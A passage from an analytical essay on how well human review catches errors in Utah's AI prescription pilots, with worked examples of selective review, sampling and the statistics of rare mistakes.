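In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The programme covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They argued that a refill only looks routine, because each one gives a clinician a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for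 months or years.

This argument about context is a good one if the doctor knows the patient. A doctor who has treated a man for ten years may notice that he has lost a lot of weight and now needs less of his blood pressure drug. A doctor hired to approve renewals from the same questionnaire that the AI used has no such advantage, and if the AI reads questionnaires more accurately than she does, her approval may add little.

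People also want someone to be responsible, but that doesn't necessarily require a reviewer, because the law can make the company liable instead. Utah's contract with Nolla Health, the company behind a newer pilot for acne, forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A harmed patient can then seek compensation from a company that can afford to improve the tool, which seems fairer than blaming a doctor who had four seconds to look. But some patients will care more about having a person consider their case, and liability doesn't provide that.

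The strongest argument for human review is that a person might stop a rare disaster. Suppose a tool makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 30 percent of these errors but wrongly overrides 0.5 percent of correct outputs. In 100,000 cases, she would prevent three deaths and introduce about 500 wrong decisions. If most of those 500 only led to an unnecessary appointment, nearly everyone would accept the trade. If many of them delayed treatment for a serious illness, her review could cause more deaths than it prevented. The low-prevalence effect also makes her more likely to miss the errors people most want her to catch, because she rarely sees them.

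### The case for reviewing selected cases

A deployer can instead send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and 60 of those errors are among the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence scores. The operator from the earlier example catches 60 percent of wrong outputs and overrides 2 percent of correct ones.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
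|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of every case | 10,000 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| Review of the 1,000 least confident outputs | 1,000 | 36 | 19 | 83 |

The same reviewer makes results worse when she checks every output but improves them when she checks only the selected tenth, because 6 percent of the selected outputs are wrong, compared with 1 percent of all outputs. She would probably catch more than 60 percent of the errors in the selected group, because errors are less rare there and she would have ten times as long for each case.

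The Swedish breast-screening trial provides evidence for removing the second reader from most cases. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest. This reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which are often ones that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen without the first reader.

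Selection by confidence misses any errors the tool makes with high confidence. In the example, 40 of the 9,000 outputs that nobody sees are wrong. A deployer can estimate the number of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of the confident outputs, but this doesn't prevent most of them.

Selection can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as in Anthropic's exemption for wholly favourable decisions. A hospital might have a doctor check every prescription for a blood thinner but few for hand cream, regardless of the tool's confidence. That seems safer when nobody yet knows whether the tool's confidence predicts its accuracy, although errors may still be very rare among the high-stakes prescriptions the doctor checks.

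### Utah's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot combines selective review with a plan to withdraw it as the record grows. Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first acne prescription through an app, without seeing a doctor. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can only choose from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

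For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a sample, which ASCO AI in Oncology describes as weekly. But according to the company, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. The company also says that physicians in the last stage review a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

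To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

How much can 100 patients reveal? Suppose the app makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 500 patients, such as recommending a retinoid cream, which doctors advise against in pregnancy, to a woman who has indicated that she is pregnant. If *p* is how often the mistake occurs, *c* the share of such mistakes that the reviewer catches and *n* the number of cases she reviews, then:

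**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ**

Even if the physician never misses an error, the chance of seeing the mistake during a first stage of 100 cases is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

| Cases reviewed | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 11% |
| 500 | 63% | 45% |
| 1,250 | 92% | 78% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 83% |

A second physician barely improves the first row, because the 100 cases usually contain no such mistake for either physician to find. A clean record over 100 patients is weak evidence even about common errors. A tool that makes a serious mistake 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of making none in 100 patients.

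Doctronic's renewal pilot requires the 1,250 cases in the third row before sampling begins, 250 with approval in advance and 1,000 with review afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce has set a stricter standard for Legion, another company whose AI renews prescriptions, requiring more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000.

Sampling finds rare mistakes slowly. If the acne app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 100 of them, a perfect reviewer would again have an 18 percent chance each month of seeing the one-in-500 mistake. Over a year her chance would rise to about 91 percent, but by then around 24 patients would have received the wrong cream. Patients who notice a side effect could reveal the problem much sooner, since a physician reviews all of those cases, but a woman who doesn't know that the cream is a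 problem would have nothing to report.

The 95 percent agreement target is also hard to interpret. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides on the Doctronic pilot, Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Some disagreements must therefore reflect ordinary differences between doctors, or errors by the doctor, as in the physics problems. If a physician and the AI both overlook the same answer in a questionnaire, the case counts as agreement. The state has someone analyse each disagreement in the Doctronic pilot and score its risk, which is much more informative than the percentage.

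The state rejected the licensing board's request to suspend the renewal pilot, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that later stages begin only if the earlier ones show the AI to be safe, that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. This response answers the board's worry about the first stage, but the board worried more about refills that no clinician assesses. For those, the state relies on the record from the earlier stages, which depends on how well the reviewing physicians notice errors.

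The state could test this by adding only a few dozen deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage, before any patient could receive them. If the physicians approved half of them, 95 percent agreement would mean little. The state could also require the count to restart after a major change to the AI, since results from the first 400 patients are less informative about a model the company installs later.

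There is still a reasonable case for letting the acne pilot proceed on this evidence. Full review takes the doctors' time that the app is meant to save, and with the app, some people who would otherwise wait months for a dermatologist will get treatment in a day. A preapproved list of creams also limits the harm a mistake can do, whether or not anyone notices it. But this case depends on acne creams being fairly safe, and 100 approved prescriptions would be weak evidence for letting an AI start patients on blood thinners.
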